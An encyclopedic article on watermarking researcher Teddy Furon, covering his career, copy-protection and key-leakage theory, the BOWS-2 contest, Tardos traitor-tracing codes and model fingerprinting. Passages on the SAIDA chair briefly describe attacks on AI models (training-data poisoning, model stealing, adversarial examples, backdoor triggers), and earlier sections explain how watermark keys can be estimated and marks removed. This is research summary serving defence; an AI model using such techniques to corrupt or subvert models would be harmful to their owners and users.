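# Teddy Furon: career and research in digital watermarking, leak tracing and AI security

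## Career: from Thomson to the Artishau team at Inria Rennes

Teddy Furon, born in 1974, is a research director at the Rennes centre of Inria, the French national research institute for digital science, where he leads the Artishau team on the security of artificial intelligence. He mainly works on digital watermarking, which hides a signal in an image, film, sound or text so that people do not notice it but a matching program can find it. He started in 1998 with copy protection for DVDs, went on to codes that trace a leaked film to whoever leaked it, and has more recently worked with Meta on watermarks for AI-generated content. The 2024 and 2025 papers listed in *Furon, Teddy*, ML Anthology's bibliography of his machine learning work, include research on cloned voices, text from language models and attacks against vision models.

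### How a watermark works

Furon and Duhamel (2001), in *Introduction aux méthodes de tatouage asymétriques*, set out the basic scheme. To embed a mark, a program draws a list of N numbers from the content, for example some of the coefficients of a mathematical transform of an image, and adds a faint signal to them:

r_w = r_o + g·w

Here r_o is the original list, w is the watermark signal and g is a small number that sets the watermark's strength. The program then rebuilds the image with the altered list. To find the mark, a second program, the extractor, extracts the corresponding list from a suspect image and scores its similarity to w. If the score exceeds a threshold, the extractor classifies the image as marked.

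The change has to stay invisible. In *Prix Bretagne jeune chercheur* (2006), an issue of the Breton popular science magazine Sciences Ouest, Furon explained that the eye spots defects more easily in uniform areas than in textures or along contours, so watermarkers hide their signal in textures and contours. They also need a secret key, which determines where and how the watermark is embedded in the content. In the scheme above, w depends on the key.

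A robust watermark survives ordinary processing such as compression, resizing or cropping, but it can still be insecure, meaning that an adversary who knows the method can learn the secret key. In 2006, Furon gave the example that researchers knew very well how to mark one image robustly, but not 1,000, because an observer with that many marked images could easily find the key by looking at them.

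An extractor can miss a mark or flag unmarked content as marked. The probability of the second error, a false alarm, is the false positive rate. Raising the threshold lowers this rate but makes the extractor more likely to miss a mark that compression has weakened.

Detecting a mark takes only one bit of information, marked or unmarked, but identifying a user takes more. Furon and Pérez-Freire (2009), in *Worst case attacks against binary probabilistic traitor tracing codes*, give the example of a video-on-demand server that hides a different identifier in each buyer's copy, so that a pirate copy can be traced to the buyer who leaked it. Twenty bits would be enough to tell a million buyers apart if nobody tampered with them. A false positive in this setting accuses an innocent person, and the risk grows with the number of customers. Meerwald and Furon (2011), in *Towards joint decoding of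 binary Tardos fingerprinting codes*, therefore limit the probability of accusing at least one innocent user. With a million users and a tolerated overall risk of one in a thousand, each innocent user's own risk has to be around one in a billion.

### From Thomson to Inria

Furon completed a DEA in digital telecommunication systems at ENST in Paris (now Télécom Paris) in 1998, according to the author note in Furon and Duhamel. The DEA was the research degree that then preceded a French doctorate. He wrote his thesis in the security laboratory of the French electronics group Thomson multimedia, which also financed the 2001 article. According to Sciences Ouest, he began the thesis in 1998 with Thomson's research centre in Rennes, on a Cifre grant, which France offers for doctoral research inside companies. He was among the first doctoral students in France to work on watermarking, and his thesis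 applied it to copy protection.

By the time the 2001 article appeared, he had moved to Belgium as a postdoctoral researcher in the TELE laboratory of the Université catholique de Louvain. He seems to have gone there before his thesis defence, which Sciences Ouest dates to 2002. In September 2003 he joined Inria in Rennes as a *chargé de recherche*, the grade below research director. He worked at Irisa, the computer science laboratory in which Inria is a partner.

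In January 2006 Furon received one of twelve Brittany young researcher prizes, given to scientists who had defended their thesis within the previous five years. He won in the new category for information technology and mathematics. The regional council had just revived the prize, which was last awarded in 2001.

Watermarking had few obvious customers then. Sciences Ouest noted that copy protection had not really taken off, since many disc burners had no extractor. Furon talked instead about hospitals, which have trouble exchanging scans because the file formats differ. A watermark could permanently bind the date and the patient's name to the image, and could also help guard the image against alteration, a sensitive matter for insurers. The magazine ranked security as the researchers' fourth priority, after invisibility, the size of the hidden message and robustness, but Furon said it was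 the part he enjoyed. He compared making watermarks to a game of cops and robbers, in which the researcher has to keep counter-attacking and repairing weaknesses.

### Linkmedia and the SAIDA chair

Before Artishau, Furon belonged to Linkmedia, an Irisa team that studies images, video and text. In its staff list from the early 2020s, Laurent Amsaleg of the CNRS, the French national research centre, is team leader, and Furon is a permanent researcher with the habilitation, the French qualification for directing doctoral theses.

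From there he ran SAIDA, a research chair on the security of AI for defence. The French national research agency ANR gave it 590,440 euros for 48 months from August 2020. As coordinator, Furon wrote the summary in ANR's *Security of AI for Defense Applications*. He opens with the strategic argument that France must keep an advantage in AI over its adversaries and that dependence on suppliers from outside Europe is a national threat. On the technical side, he writes that armed forces use AI mainly to process information, much of it confidential and some of it from sources they cannot fully trust, and that an adversary who manipulates this data can make a system miss an event or raise a false alarm. He distinguishes reliability, which means maintaining performance under uncertainty, from security, which means resisting deliberate attack, and says a defence system needs both.

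In some of the attacks that SAIDA covered, an adversary poisons the training data by adding examples that teach the model something false. In others, an adversary queries the trained model to steal its parameters or infer what sensitive data it was trained on. SAIDA also covered adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model give the wrong answer. Furon proposed to study these attacks partly through statistics and partly through what specialists in watermarking and image forensics already knew about adversaries.

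That second idea explains how a watermarking researcher came to lead a chair on AI security. Defeating a watermark extractor means finding the smallest change to an image that pushes its score below the threshold. This is geometrically much the same as fooling an image classifier with the smallest change that moves the image across the boundary between two classes. Watermarkers had been working on their version of the problem since the 1990s, and in the application Furon presented the transfer of their lessons as a potential breakthrough for machine learning.

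Furon's earlier work also covered the statistical side. An engineer cannot check a failure rate of one in a billion by ordinary trials, because billions of trials might produce only a handful of failures. Meerwald and Furon faced this problem in 2011 when setting a threshold for accusing users, and they used an estimator designed for rare events. SAIDA brought in mathematicians who specialise in rare-event estimation, and in 2024 Furon and Karim Tit, one of the chair's doctoral students, published a method that uses adversarial attacks to speed up the estimation of a neural network's reliability.

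Linkmedia's *SAIDA* lists the other researchers as Amsaleg, Erwan Le Merrer and Mathias Rousset from two other Inria teams, and Patrick Bas from CRIStAL, a computer science laboratory in Lille. Two companies had doctoral students in the project. Tit worked on robustness to uncertainties with Thales, the defence electronics group, and Samuel Tap worked on machine learning with encrypted data with Zama, a cryptography company. Among the Inria students, Benoit Bonnet studied attacks by an adversary who can inspect the model. Thibault Maho studied the harder case of a black box, a model that an adversary can query but not inspect. He also worked on model fingerprints, which identify a model by its answers. Kassem Kallas, a postdoctoral researcher, studied watermarks for neural networks, as well as backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave.

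### Artishau

Furon's present team, Artishau, took over this agenda in 2024. Its full name translates as "artificial intelligence: security, traceability and audit", and its parent institutions are Inria and the Université de Rennes. Artishau is what Inria calls a project-team. Donikian (2025) explains in *Panorama de la R&D à Inria pour les industries culturelles et créatives* that such a team has 10 to 30 members, its own scientific programme and budget, an international evaluation every four years and a maximum life of twelve years.

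Descriptions of Furon as a current member of Linkmedia are therefore out of date, but they are easy to find because the old staff list is still online. Even *Projet COMPROMIS Lot 3* (Rosenberger, Bas and colleagues, 2026), a report Furon co-wrote on protecting multimedia content, assigns one of the project's tasks to Linkmedia. RNSR's *ARTISHAU* (2024), the team's record in the official French register of research structures, wrongly lists the unit as closed. Donikian presented it as a newly created team under Furon in December 2025. In January 2026, Gesny, a doctoral student there under Furon and Eva Giboulot, announced that a major machine learning conference had accepted a paper on watermarking image generators.

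Donikian gives the team three aims: securing models from training onwards, checking whether models already online comply with the rules, and identifying cases where AI damages people's trust. The third includes much work on images, which he divides into active and passive methods.

An active method adds information to the content beforehand. In one of the team's designs, a program writes a caption for a picture, such as "a nice day at the coliseum in rome", and hides it in the picture as a watermark. The recipient extracts the caption, along with a measure of confidence, and compares it with the picture. If someone has edited the picture to show the Colosseum on fire, the two no longer match. The recipient learns what the picture originally showed and can judge the alteration, whereas a simple alarm would only tell them that something had changed.

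Passive methods don't need a mark, so they work on content that nobody thought to mark, but they have no secret key to rely on. One approach is to search the web for near-copies of an image and have a program describe the differences in words, which gives a clue to what the forger intended. Sometimes the image is intact and the text around it is false. Donikian's example pairs two captions about graffiti on a trade union's premises, one placing the scene in Algiers in October 2019 and the other in Kairouan, Tunisia, in January 2014. Comparing captions can expose an old photograph passed off as news. For deepfakes, the team looks at how a face moves. A detector can learn from both real and fake videos, or from real ones alone and flag whatever departs from them. It can also specialise in one person's facial habits.

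### Prize, start-ups and advisory work

In November 2025 Furon received the 20,000-euro innovation prize that Inria, the Académie des sciences and the software company Dassault Systèmes award jointly. According to the Académie's *Lauréats des prix en 2025* (2025), the prize goes to scientists in computer science and mathematics who have been particularly active in innovation and in moving research into use outside the laboratory. A team of up to six can win it, but Furon was the sole laureate. The citation covers his research on the security of multimedia content, with watermarking and leak tracing as applications, and on the security of deep neural networks against adversarial examples, poisoning and the theft of training data.

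Part of the technology transfer went through Meta. In his *Short Bio*, Fernandez names Furon as one of the three advisers of his doctorate, which he did jointly at Inria Rennes and at FAIR, Meta's fundamental AI research laboratory. He also reports that Meta has used FAIR's watermarking research in production. Another part went through start-ups. Donikian credits Artishau with creating two, one in digital watermarking and one in the identification of AI-generated content, which he dates to 2015 and 2025 in his list of Inria spin-offs. The watermarking company predates the team by nine years, so it must have grown out of earlier research in Rennes. Donikian credits the team as a whole and assigns Furon no personal role in either company.

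In 2025 a working group of MEDEF, the main French employers' federation, and the think tank La villa numeris consulted Furon for *Marquer le réel*, a paper published that year on disinformation against companies. Others consulted included the head of Viginum, the French government service that watches for foreign digital interference, and the innovation director of the music service Deezer. The group wants companies to watermark their genuine communications so that the public can recognise a forgery by the missing mark.

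The group gives a false positive rate of one in a million for watermarking, which can fall to one in a billion at the risk of making the system less robust. A platform that checked a billion unmarked images would wrongly flag about a thousand at the higher rate and about one at the lower. The group also maintains that AI cannot generate a marker. This claim is too strong, because image generators can watermark their own output, and Artishau works on such methods. A mark therefore proves authenticity only if the extractor can tell whose key produced it.

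Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to make synthetic content detectable as such. Donikian lists the EU working group on transparency under Article 50 alongside Artishau's research on watermarking generated content, which connects the team to the group, but he does not name Furon as a member.

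## Copy protection and the security of watermarks

### The DVD problem

Furon's thesis work at Thomson concerned films sold on DVD, which buyers could copy and pass on. Furon and Duhamel distinguish copy protection from copyright protection. A copy-protection system defends the commercial value of a film and does not try to prove who made it or find out who copied it. It also has to allow legal copying, since buyers may make backups and record television for themselves. Industry working groups at the time gave each work one of four statuses: free to copy, copy once, no further copies, and never copy. The owner of a "copy once" disc could make several backups, but nobody could copy a backup. This was supposed to make the number of illegal copies grow linearly rather than exponentially.

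Furon and Duhamel cite an estimate that households, skilled hobbyists and organised criminals each made about the same number of illegal copies. Technical barriers would not stop the criminals, and the courts could not pursue every household. A cheap system inside consumer devices was therefore mainly meant, in the words of the industry's motto, to "keep honest people honest".

Encryption was the first barrier, but a player has to decrypt a film before anyone can watch it. A buyer could record the decrypted signal on its way to the screen and compress it again, which gave a slightly worse copy with no encryption. A watermark survives this conversion, so licensed players were meant to refuse any unencrypted film that contained one. Film distributors could not force manufacturers to build a watermark extractor into their players, so they planned to give the decryption key only to those that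 did.

One bit is enough for this purpose, but the system that Bloom, Cox and colleagues described in 1999 also used the watermark to carry copy-control information. By 2001 the industry's Copy Protection Technical Working Group had debated for four years without agreeing on a standard for video watermarks. Many people doubted that the second barrier would work, and nobody had settled who would pay for it.

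### Why an extractor in every player endangers the key

The basic scheme's extractor needs the watermark signal w, so w acts as the secret key and every player contains it. Furon and Duhamel judged the scheme by Kerckhoffs' principle, an 1883 rule of cryptography that a system must stay secure even if the adversary knows everything about it except the key. They doubted that a consumer product could keep its algorithm secret for more than two years. Hackers had already broken CSS, the secret encryption algorithm used on DVDs.

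The discs themselves give the key away, because all of them carry the same mark. An adversary can average the lists of numbers drawn from T marked films:

(1/T) · Σ r_w,i ≈ E[r_o] + g·w

The films' own contributions average out to E[r_o], which anyone can estimate. Subtracting this estimate leaves g·w, which the adversary can then remove from any film with less damage than heavy compression would cause. According to Furon and Duhamel, Craver and Stern broke one of the watermarks proposed for the Secure Digital Music Initiative in this way. If a distributor starts marking a film that is already on sale without a mark, the adversary only needs to compare the two versions.

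The players leak information too. An owner can feed a sealed player any number of inputs and see which ones it accepts. The watermarking researcher Ton Kalker had shown that an owner could work out w from these yes-or-no answers after a number of tries proportional to N, the length of the list. A key as long as the film would help, but players could not store it or stay synchronised with the program that embedded the watermark.

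### A mark that the extractor does not know

Furon and Duhamel first presented their answer, an asymmetric method, in 1999. Its extractor does not need the secrets used for embedding. It checks for a statistical property that a great many different marks share. Thomson applied for a patent in May 2000 with Furon and Duhamel as inventors.

To mark a film, the program draws a fresh random sequence v. This is white noise, meaning that it has equal power at all frequencies. The program then passes v through a secret filter h, which strengthens some frequencies and weakens others. Next it shuffles the result with a secret permutation π, so that the sequence looks like white noise again, and adds it to the film's numbers:

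r_w[n] = r_o[n] + g[n]·(h⊗v)[π(n)]

The symbol ⊗ stands for filtering, and g[n] sets the strength at each position.

The extractor reverses the shuffling and measures the spectrum, the distribution of power over frequencies. In an unmarked film, this leaves the numbers scrambled, so the spectrum is roughly flat. In a marked film, it puts the filtered noise back in order, so the spectrum takes on the filter's shape, |H(f)|². The extractor classifies the film as marked if the shaped spectrum fits sufficiently better than the flat one. It needs the reverse permutation and the shape |H(f)|, but neither v nor h itself.

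Averaging films no longer works, because each has its own mark. An adversary who has both versions of one film learns only that film's mark and still has to find the permutation. A list of 2,048 numbers has about 2^19000 possible orderings, but Furon and Duhamel call this figure too optimistic because a program generates the permutation from a short seed of L bits. They estimate that trying every seed would take 2^(L−46) years at one try per microsecond, which is about 260,000 years for a 64-bit seed. For a list of N numbers, an attack that repeatedly tests a player's decisions takes on the order of N² tries instead of N. At one decision every ten seconds, that is more than a year instead of six hours.

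The drawback of the asymmetric scheme is a weaker signal for the extractor. Let G be the power of the mark relative to the film, typically about 1/100. The gap between the scores of marked and unmarked films, relative to their random spread, grows as √(GN) in the conventional scheme but only as G√N in the asymmetric one, so it is about ten times smaller for the same N. Furon and Duhamel say that lists about ten times longer make up for this. Their formula suggests closer to a hundred times, because the gap grows only with the square root of N. Either way, each player needs more memory and computing time. The method was also slightly less robust to JPEG compression in their image tests, working down to a quality of 10%, compared with 5% for a conventional extractor and 3% for a better one.

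In *Is Asymmetric Watermarking Necessary or Sufficient?* (2002), Miller argued that hiding the embedding secret does not make a watermark secure. An adversary who has taken a player apart can search for the nearest version of a film that the player's extractor classifies as unmarked, and that version is usually close enough to the original to be worth having. Miller reports that an attack that flattened the spectrum defeated early versions of Furon and Duhamel's method, and he thought a more careful search might defeat later ones. He also credits Furon with an attack on a rival asymmetric scheme.

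Furon and Duhamel (2000) tested malicious attacks and found that they made the signal unusable. The shuffling helps because it separates the numbers that the extractor tests from those an adversary could use to judge the visible damage. This defence covers only the attacks they tried, and in 2001 they were still looking for better attacks. As Miller argued more generally, security depends on which altered films the extractor still recognises, whatever secrets were used in the embedding. In *An Asymmetric Watermarking Method* (2003), Furon and Duhamel presented their work only as a step towards proving that Kerckhoffs' principle can hold in copy protection.

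### Measuring how a key leaks

Each of these security estimates applied to only one method. Furon, François Cayre and Caroline Fontaine offered a general measure in the journal article *Watermarking security* (2005), which defines the security level as the number of observations an adversary needs to estimate the secret key.

*Watermarking security part I* (Cayre, Fontaine and Furon, 2005), the conference version of the theory, begins by sharpening the distinction between robustness and security. It treats ordinary processing, such as compression, as a matter of robustness, even when a pirate uses it on purpose to remove the mark. Security concerns an adversary who tries to gain access to the hidden channel itself, to remove, read or write messages. Slides from *Fabriano*, a French project in which Furon's team took part, show the practical difference. An attack on robustness leaves the pirate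 with an image at 22 decibels, on a scale where higher means closer to the original, while an attack on security leaves one at 36. The first image has about 25 times the squared error of the second.

How fast a key leaks depends on what the adversary can see. Cayre and colleagues analyse three cases:

- In a watermarked-only attack, the adversary has marked content and nothing else.
- In a known-message attack, the adversary also knows the hidden messages, for example an author's name or a film's copy status.
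- In a known-original attack, the adversary has the same content with and without the mark.

Cayre and colleagues consider an adversary who has both the original and the watermarked copy of a film. This adversary has no reason to remove the mark from that film, but wants the key in order to attack other films marked with it later. Such pairs could come from old films first released without copy protection. Cayre and colleagues also assume that pirates know the algorithm, because nobody can measure how long it will stay secret, so a designer cannot rely on its secrecy. They leave collusion, in which several recipients combine their copies, for later study.

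The theory uses two measures of leakage because there are two kinds of key. For a key chosen from a finite list, it uses Shannon's mutual information. The adversary starts with an uncertainty H(K) about the key K, and after observations O the remaining uncertainty is

H(K|O) = H(K) − I(K;O)

where I(K;O) is the information that has leaked. When the remaining uncertainty reaches zero, only one key is possible.

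In one example scheme, the embedder draws 512 bits from an image and replaces 64 of them with a message, at positions listed in the key. An adversary who sees only marked images with random messages learns nothing about the key, however many images there are. If the adversary also knows the messages, each new image rules out about half of the wrong candidates for each position, so about log₂ 512 = 9 images disclose the key. If the adversary has the original images instead, about log₂ 64 = 6 pairs of original and marked images reveal which positions carry the message but not their order. The adversary can then erase the message but cannot read it or write a new one. The perfect secrecy in the first case depends on the message changing between images, because if every image carries the same message, the bits that never vary reveal its positions.

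In most schemes, the watermark signals are continuous numbers, for which remaining uncertainty has no such simple meaning. For these signals, Cayre and colleagues use Fisher information, which measures how sharply the probability of the observed data changes when the key changes slightly. Its inverse sets a lower limit on the squared error of any unbiased estimate of the key. Information from independent observations adds up, so the squared error can fall in inverse proportion to the number of observations.

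They apply this to spread spectrum, as specialists call the basic scheme, here with one secret pattern for each hidden bit. For N_c hidden bits, image numbers with variance σ² and a mark of strength γ, the security level is

N* = N_c·σ²/γ²

A fainter mark therefore leaks information more slowly, and so does a mark whose strength is divided among more bits. The researchers were surprised to find that the security level is about the same whether or not the adversary knows the messages. However, an adversary who doesn't know them cannot tell which pattern carries which bit, or which sign stands for a one.

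According to the *Fabriano* slides, the tests on image collections showed low security levels, around 1,000 images. The tests covered spread spectrum and quantization index modulation, which hides bits by rounding numbers to one of several grids.

A simple calculation shows why 1,000 images can be enough. Suppose one component of the key has size 1 and each image adds noise with a standard deviation of 10. With a single image, guessing the component's sign from the observed number would be right only about 54% of the time. Averaging 1,000 images divides the noise's standard deviation by √1000, to about 0.32. The component is then about three times the size of the noise, and the guess is right more than 99.9% of the time.

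The calculation works only if every image carries the same mark, with the same sign, at the same place. The noise must be independent from one image to the next, and the adversary must know its average value and how to obtain the numbers from the image. If the hidden message changes, the component's sign changes with it and the average tends towards zero. *Watermarking security part two* (Cayre, Fontaine and Furon, 2005) handles this harder case with blind source separation, a family of statistical methods for recovering signals from a mixture. A fresh key for each image would defeat both approaches.

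In the *Fabriano* slides, the researchers complain that the watermarking community was not yet aware of the problem. They insist that they are not hackers and that they estimate security levels to warn the field.

### Broken Arrows and the BOWS-2 contest

Public contests let outsiders test such estimates. *Lessons from the BOWS Contest* (Westfeld, 2006) describes the first "Break Our Watermarking System" contest as a way to learn how weak a system was, with no claim that it was unbreakable. Participants had to remove the mark while keeping image quality as high as possible. The second contest, BOWS-2, ran from 17 July 2007 to 17 April 2008 under the European research network ECRYPT, according to the IEEE Signal Processing Society's *break our watermarking system 2nd ed*.

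Furon and Patrick Bas designed the watermark for BOWS-2 and described it in *Broken Arrows* (2008). It carries no message, so the extractor detects only whether it is present. The program reduces 258,048 numbers drawn from an image to a point in a 256-dimensional space. The extractor counts the image as marked if this point lies inside any of thirty double cones, whose axes are at right angles to one another. To embed the watermark, the program moves the point into the nearest cone. One security precaution was to use several cones, which make the watermark more varied than a single fixed pattern would. In tests on 2,000 images, Furon and Bas kept the false positive rate below three in a million and the image quality at 43 decibels.

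The contest showed that a robust watermark is not necessarily secure. *Better security levels for broken arrows* (2010) reports that the Broken Arrows scheme proved very robust in the first episode. In the second and third episodes, participants could observe many images marked with the same key, and they found security flaws serious enough to rule out the scheme for tracing leaked copies. In *Two key estimation techniques for the broken arrows watermarking scheme* (2009), Bas and Westfeld presented two ways to estimate the scheme's key.

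### Effective key length

The 2005 measures describe how much an adversary knows about the key but not how much knowledge is enough. In cryptography a nearly correct key is useless, whereas an approximate watermark key may work. In 2012 Bas and Furon, in *Key Length Estimation of Zero-Bit Watermarking Schemes*, took account of this with the effective key length:

ℓ = −log₂ P

P is the probability that a guessed key detects the mark in a required share of marked images, such as 95%. In a simple form of quantization index modulation, a random guess succeeds half the time, so the effective key length is one bit, no matter how long the nominal key is.

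For Broken Arrows, they calculated about 35 bits for each cone and therefore at least 1,050 bits for all thirty. But the contest software generated its key from a 128-bit seed, which limited the effective key length to 128 bits. Guessing the key at random was still hopeless, but the figure assumes an adversary who has seen no marked images.

In Bas and Furon's experiments, the effective key length fell sharply once a simulated adversary saw marked content, and no experiment used more than about 14 examples. The experiments used a single cone in 128 dimensions and a host signal with only three to five times the power of the mark. Marks in real images are much fainter, so the number of examples does not apply to real images.

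Bas and Furon also compared the embedding rule of Broken Arrows with one by Comesaña, Merhav and Barni, which leaves marked content further from the axis of the cone. The second rule was already known to be more robust against random noise, and it also had the longer effective key, so in this case at least, designers did not have to give up robustness to gain security. Content close to the axis makes the axis easier to estimate, and a rough estimate then works for most of that content.

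## Tracing leaked films and copied AI models to their source

If every customer receives a differently marked copy of a film, a leaked copy can be traced to the customer who received it, unless several customers collude and combine their copies. Traitor tracing uses special codes to withstand this attack.

### Two versions of every segment

Blayer and Tassa describe the usual arrangement in *Improved Versions of Tardos’ Fingerprinting Scheme*. The distributor cuts the film into m short segments and makes two versions of each, which look the same but carry different watermarks, 0 and 1. Each customer receives a different sequence of versions, which forms a personal string of m bits. If several customers splice their copies together, the resulting string may match no customer's, or it may resemble an innocent customer's.

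Under the marking assumption, colluders can alter only the positions where their copies differ. If all of them received version 1 of a segment, the leaked film contains version 1. Furon and Pérez-Freire point out that this holds for different reasons in cryptography and in watermarking. In the original model, by the cryptographers Dan Boneh and James Shaw, colluders cannot find a hidden bit unless their copies differ there. With a film, they know where the segments are, but without the secret key they cannot produce a version that none of them received. They may also be unable to tell which version stands for 1.

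When each segment of a film has only two versions, some risk of error in tracing a leak is unavoidable. Suppose that every segment of a leaked film shows the version that at least two of three particular customers received. Any two of the three could have made the leaked film, because it matches their copies wherever the two agree, and they had both versions to choose from wherever they differ. No customer belongs to all three pairs, so the distributor cannot accuse anyone with certainty.

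### Tardos's code

Tardos (2003), in *Optimal Probabilistic Fingerprint Codes*, accepted a small risk of error and drew the whole code at random. The resulting strings are about the square root of the length that Boneh and Shaw needed, and Tardos proved that no code can be much shorter, apart from a constant factor. The procedure has four steps:

1. For each position, the distributor draws a bias p between 0 and 1 and keeps it secret. The distribution, f(p) = 1/(π√(p(1−p))), favours values near 0 and 1.
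2. For each user, the distributor draws a bit at every position, which is 1 with probability p.
3. When a leak appears, the distributor compares its string with each user's and adds up a score over the positions where the leak shows a 1. A user who also has a 1 gains √((1−p)/p), and a user who has a 0 loses √(p/(1−p)).
4. The distributor accuses every user whose score exceeds a threshold.

At a position with p = 0.2 where the leak shows a 1, a user holding a 1 gains √(0.8/0.2) = 2, and a user holding a 0 loses √(0.2/0.8) = 0.5. An innocent user has a 1 with probability 0.2, so their expected score is 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0. A match on a rare bit counts for more because few innocent users share it. With p = 0.8, the same match would add only 0.5.

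Innocent scores therefore wander around zero, and their typical distance from it grows as √m. The colluders supplied every bit of the leak, so their combined score grows in proportion to m, but they share it among c people. For m/c to stand out from √m, the length has to grow as c². Tardos's formula is

m = 100 · c² · ⌈ln(1/ε)⌉

where c is the largest number of colluders the code should withstand, ε is the probability of accusing a given innocent user, and the brackets mean rounding up. For ten colluders and ε of one in a million, ln(1/ε) is 13.8, which rounds up to 14, and the code needs 140,000 bits. At one in a billion, the risk per user that a service with a million customers can tolerate, the length rises to 210,000 bits.

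A two-hour film cut into three-second segments, with one bit in each, can carry only 2,400 bits, far fewer than that code needs. Much of the later research, including Furon's, was therefore about how short the code could be.

Blayer and Tassa found that Tardos had chosen several constants arbitrarily. They proved that a code about a quarter as long is enough, and in their simulations a sixteenth of the length was usually sufficient. They also questioned the balance of errors in Tardos's formula, which makes it far less likely that all the colluders escape than that an innocent user is accused, although a false accusation is the worse mistake. A system that missed three leaks out of four would still catch a persistent offender after only four leaks on average.

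### The worst way to mix copies

The average and spread of the scores depend on the number of colluders but not on how they mix their copies, at least in a later version of the scoring that also counts positions where the leak shows a 0. Researchers had concluded from this that no mixing strategy was worse than another, and Furon had explained this reasoning in 2008. In *Estimating the minimal length of Tardos code* (2009), Furon, Pérez-Freire and colleagues called it flawed in practice, because the average and spread determine the error rates only if the scores follow a bell curve exactly, which would require an infinitely long code. Furon's address on this paper is Thomson's security laboratory, not Inria.

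They describe a strategy by the probabilities θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_c, where θ_k is the chance that the leak has a 1 where k of the c colluders have a 1. The marking assumption fixes θ₀ = 0 and θ_c = 1, and the colluders choose the rest. The worst-case attack minimises the information the leaked string gives about any one colluder's string.

For three colluders, the strategy is (0, 0.652, 0.348, 1). When their copies split two to one, they use the minority version about 65% of the time. Five colluders should always follow the majority when their copies split three to two, but use the minority version 59% of the time when they split four to one. These strategies treat 0 and 1 alike, so the colluders only have to count matching clips and don't need to know which version stands for 1.

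Furon and Pérez-Freire found that the collusion strategies researchers usually tested, such as always following the majority or always the minority, were far from the most damaging and could make a code look much better than it was. They also found that tracing would still be possible in theory if the colluders had learned all the secret biases, because even then they could not remove all the information from the leak.

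### Estimating very small error rates

To find out how short a code can be, researchers have to measure error rates too small for ordinary trials. Cérou, Furon and Guyader (2008), in *Experimental Assessment of the Reliability for Watermarking and Fingerprinting Schemes*, give the example of DVD copy protection, for which the industry's working group allowed at most one false alarm in 400 hours of video. Checking this accurately would mean running an extractor on unmarked video for 40,000 hours, or more than four years.

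Their method breaks a rare event into a chain of likelier ones. To estimate how often an innocent string's score s exceeds a high threshold τ, a program uses a series of lower thresholds:

P(s > τ) = P(s > τ₁) · P(s > τ₂ | s > τ₁) · … · P(s > τ | s > τ_last)

Suppose the program starts with 1,000 random strings and keeps the higher-scoring half, which sets the first threshold. It copies the survivors to get back to 1,000 and redraws a few bits of each string using the right biases. If a string's new score falls below the threshold, the program undoes the change. Then it raises the threshold to keep the higher-scoring half again. Each round halves the probability, so about 30 rounds reach one in a billion. The program computes roughly 30,000 scores to get there, whereas ordinary trials would need several billion. The estimate tends to be slightly too high, which is safer than too low when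 the rare event is a false accusation.

With this tool, Furon and colleagues tested codes of 100 to 600 bits against three to five colluders using the worst-case attack. Against four colluders, a 600-bit code kept the risk of accusing a given innocent user and the risk of missing every colluder at about one in 1,900 each. For the same risks, Tardos's original formula gives a length of 12,800 bits. The results are consistent because the formula gives a length that is proven to be enough, while the simulation estimates the length actually needed. A risk of one in 1,900 is still much too high for a large service, since it would mean about 500 false accusations among a million users.

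The required length also depends on how well the watermark survives. After mixing their copies, colluders can compress the film so heavily that the extractor misreads some bits. In the simulations, a 5% bit error rate raised the factor in front of c² ln(1/ε) by about 20%, and a 10% rate raised it by about 50%.

### Scoring groups of users

A single decoder scores one user at a time, which ignores some of the evidence because one colluder's string explains only part of the leak. A joint decoder scores groups of users, because the colluders' strings together explain all of it. But a million users form about 500 billion pairs, and far more groups of three or four.

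Meerwald and Furon made the idea practical by scoring users individually first. Their program infers from the leak how the colluders probably mixed their copies, without needing to know how many colluders there were, and uses this to score every user. If nobody exceeds the threshold, it scores the highest-scoring users in pairs, then in groups of three, four and five. It shortens the list of suspects at each stage to keep the number of groups near 4.5 million, which allows about 3,000 suspects for pairs and fewer than 60 for groups of five.

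A group with a high enough score almost certainly contains a colluder, but some of its members may be innocent. The program therefore tests each member separately, assuming the others are guilty, before it accuses anyone. It then uses the accused user's string to refine the search for the other colluders. It sets the thresholds by applying rare-event estimation to newly generated strings, which cannot have contributed to the leak because no customer received them.

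Meerwald and Furon compared code lengths for a million users, an error rate of one in a thousand and the worst-case attack against a single decoder:

| Colluders | Code by Nuida and colleagues | Tardos code, standard symmetric score | Tardos code, new single decoder | Tardos code, joint decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 253 | 416 | 368 | 304 |
| 3 | 877 | 864 | 776 | 584 |
| 4 | 1,454 | 1,472 | 1,152 | 904 |
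| 6 | 3,640 | 2,944 | 2,304 | 1,616 |
| 8 | 6,815 | 5,248 | 3,712 | 2,688 |

The lengths for Nuida and colleagues' code come from mathematical analysis, and the others come from simulation. For eight colluders, the joint decoder needs about half as many bits as the standard score. A two-hour film split into three-second clips could hold the six-colluder code but would be slightly too short for the eight-colluder one. Decoding took a couple of minutes on an ordinary computer.

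Meerwald and Furon call the marking assumption unrealistic for multimedia, because colluders can also blend their copies, for example by averaging the pixels, and add noise. The extractor then gets a value between 0 and 1, which their "soft" decoder uses directly instead of rounding it to the nearest bit. The largest test had 33,554,432 users, a 7,440-bit code and noise as strong as the watermark signal, with the risk of accusing any innocent user set at one in a thousand. The decoder identified all the colluders when five spliced their copies, and an average of 4.5 when eight did. When ten colluders averaged their copies, it identified 2.6 on average and none in 4.6% of cases. Soft decoding helped a great deal in these large tests, but scoring groups added very little.

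Nobody knows the worst attack against this decoder, because its mix of single and group scores is too complicated to analyse. Meerwald and Furon's best guess is interleaving, in which the colluders take each segment from one of their copies, chosen at random. The decoder will miss a colluder who contributes almost nothing to the leak. The code also depends on the watermark that carries it. If colluders learned the watermark's key, as participants in BOWS-2 did, they could write bits that none of them had received.

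Laarhoven later gave explicit single and joint decoders that provably reach the theoretical limit in many settings (*Asymptotics of Fingerprinting and Group Testing*, 2014). His proofs concern very large groups of colluders, so they do not show which decoder is best against four or five.

### Recognising a copied model by its mistakes

AI models can leak too. Someone who steals an image classifier can offer it as an online service, which the owner can query but not inspect. The thief can also compress or slightly retrain the model, which changes some of its answers but keeps most of its accuracy.

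A fingerprint can identify a model without a mark placed in it beforehand. *IPGuard* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2019) extracts one from a finished classifier by creating images close to the boundaries between its classes, where models differ most. Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022) found in *FBI* that ordinary photographs are enough. Such photographs take no effort to create, and the service running the model has less reason to reject them as suspicious.

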